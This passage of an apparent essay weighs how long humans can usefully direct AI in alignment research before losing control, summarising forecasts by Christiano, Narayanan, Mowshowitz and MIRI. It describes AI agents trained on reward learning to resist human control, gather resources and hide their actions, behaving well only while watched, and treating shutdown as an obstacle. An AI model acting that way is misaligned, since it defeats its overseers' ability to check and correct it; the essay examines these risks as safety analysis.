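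Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. Narayanan expects the same pattern in other cognitive jobs, with AI taking over the work that people understand well enough to specify as tasks. People would still do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He also worries that researchers who use similar models will end up with similar ideas, which could slow the field as a whole even as each researcher gets more done.

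Narayanan considers the remaining human work good for safety. He thinks people don't need to supervise every task if the whole process has enough points where they can see what is happening and companies invest enough in understanding and controlling their AI. People could lose this control, he thinks, if AI research became a closed loop without them. On his view, the useful period therefore ends when someone decides to close the loop, which regulators could target more easily than a threshold of computing power. He quotes a new OpenAI post that partly supports his view, saying that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely.

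METR's assessment, published less than two months later, is some evidence against this argument. People at Anthropic were still doing the work between the tasks, yet AI had already sped up progress substantially. Narayanan could reply that benchmark scores aren't true progress, which he thinks people can recognise only in retrospect. That is a fair point about science, but the end of the useful period depends on what AI can do, including hacking and deception, whether or not it has produced lasting scientific work.

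Slow adoption in other industries doesn't support Narayanan's case much either, because AI companies adopt their own models first. One company that automated its whole research process could end the period while most hospitals and law firms were still learning to use older models. The case therefore depends on people continuing to do the work between the tasks, which depends partly on whether companies under competitive pressure want to keep them there.

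### Solving alignment during the explosion

Christiano expects much less time. When he joined the OpenAI board in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. By November he was more worried. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen, he called the risk of AI takeover over the next year more like 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

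The rise from 4% may be smaller than it looks. On a ratio scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so his September figure would also have been nearer 10% than 1%. His estimate if developers go ahead at full speed is more striking, at "significantly more" than 10%. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, he must think people would lose control in well over 30% of the futures where superintelligence arrives within the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

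Christiano thinks today's alignment methods will eventually stop being enough. Companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach an agent to resist human control, gather resources and hide what it has done. He thinks recent incidents show that this risk is more than theoretical. According to Patel's summary of the interview, developers can get through the next few generations of models by fixing reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task) and building better graders, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

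An intelligence explosion would use up those few generations very quickly. At the pace Christiano thinks possible, fully automated research would make about a year and a half of progress every month. If people took four months to develop and test an alignment method, AI would advance by about six years' worth in the meantime. Only AIs would work fast enough to keep up, so the hope is that they will find the missing method during the explosion itself. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes this as the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan, and paraphrases Christiano as saying that things will probably end badly if the AIs don't think of something clever that people haven't.

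"No single approach" does not rule out success from trying several. With invented numbers, if three approaches each had an independent 30% chance of working, there would be a 66% chance that at least one worked. But approaches that all rely on people recognising bad behaviour would tend to fail together. People would also have to know which approach had worked before relying on it for a superintelligence.

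All this puts the most important alignment work in the last months of the useful period, when people are least able to check it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano instead wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until their security is good enough to prevent theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. A company that slowed down during an intelligence explosion could lose its models or methods to a rival that didn't, so poor security makes it harder to lengthen the useful period later.

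Fixing security would take at least several months and possibly six to 12. Christiano fears that only about that much time is left. He admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

By his own estimate, superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year. The evidence that moved him was METR's assessment and hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so those results are weaker evidence about whether AI can choose good experiments, which full automation of AI research would require. Still, a one-in-three chance of something this dangerous would justify better security even if the estimate were off by a factor of two.

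### Planning for either length

Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. When progress is accelerating, a small error in estimating the rate of acceleration can move the forecast date of a milestone by years. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if AI still hadn't come close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed down AI development.

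Mowshowitz concludes from this that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. In alignment research, a company would break the first rule if it only trained new specialists, who might need four years, and the second if it moved all its experienced people to emergency work and trained nobody. Preparing benchmarks and research proposals for AI to use should be useful either way.

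Mowshowitz also says people often confuse the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, with the date when AIs are visibly in charge, which may come later. The useful period ends by the point of no return at the latest, so anyone who waits for a visible takeover attempt will overestimate its length. He thinks humanity could realistically pass that point during 2027, though he calls this unlikely. He hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year.

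### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, don't think people can use unaligned AI to align superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) calls such plans unsound. At the time, MIRI didn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Its leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

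Solving alignment is a long and difficult project, and an AI that did it would have to keep going through many setbacks. MIRI argues that this kind of persistence is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes, but it keeps playing to win. Similarly, a capable AI with a goal would treat people who wanted to shut it down or change its goal as obstacles. MIRI also doesn't think developers can choose the goal, because they train for behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training.

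Testing wouldn't reveal the problem, because an AI with no real chance of taking over may behave well for that reason. MIRI compares this kind of testing to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. People can therefore only truly test their methods on an AI that could take over, and if the methods fail, they don't get another attempt.

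If this is right, there is no useful period, at least for the research that matters most, because any AI strong enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust with the job. Even if there were a range of capability that was both safe and useful, MIRI would expect AI to cross it quickly. In the board game Go, AI went from never having beaten the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in about a year.

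MIRI wants a worldwide halt because it thinks solving alignment could take several generations of researchers. It doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* allows that people might solve it with a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

The usual reply is that no single AI has to solve all of alignment. Chen and colleagues' agents found better fixes for known failures than human researchers had proposed, and those agents were far from being able to take over the world. Greenblatt thinks even a scheming AI could do a lot of useful safety research under the right restrictions. Some results also require very little trust in the AI that produced them. If a computer can check every step of a proof, people can rely on its logic even if a misaligned AI wrote it, although they still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions hold for a real model.

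The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving wants to use AI in roughly this way. In an interview with Reed, he describes a plan by the organisation Resolution to combine excellent mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists with extensive AI automation. These researchers could be useful even if they don't succeed in aligning anything, because showing that an approach has a fundamental flaw could rule out a dangerous way of training AI or give companies a reason to slow down.

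Others doubt MIRI's inference from strange AI motives to near-certain catastrophe. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, argues that doom doesn't follow from AI having alien motivations. An AI with odd aims might still do honest research in the situations people actually put it in. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI takeover is plausible but finds Yudkowsky's case for a probability above 98% much weaker than he claims.

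MIRI answers the examples well by arguing that many problems that matter for superintelligence don't show up in AI too weak to be dangerous. Fixing ten known failures in a small model may reveal little about those problems. Someone also has to recognise a correct solution, and MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme run by people could do so.

The reply to MIRI therefore works only if people have time as well as manageable AI. They would have to choose the small problems, check the results and decide what they add up to. Narayanan expects humans to keep doing this work of connecting tasks. They may have more than a decade for it if Erdil's median is right. But if they have only months, as Christiano fears, AIs would have to combine the results too, and MIRI thinks only a dangerous AI could do such long, hard-to-check work.
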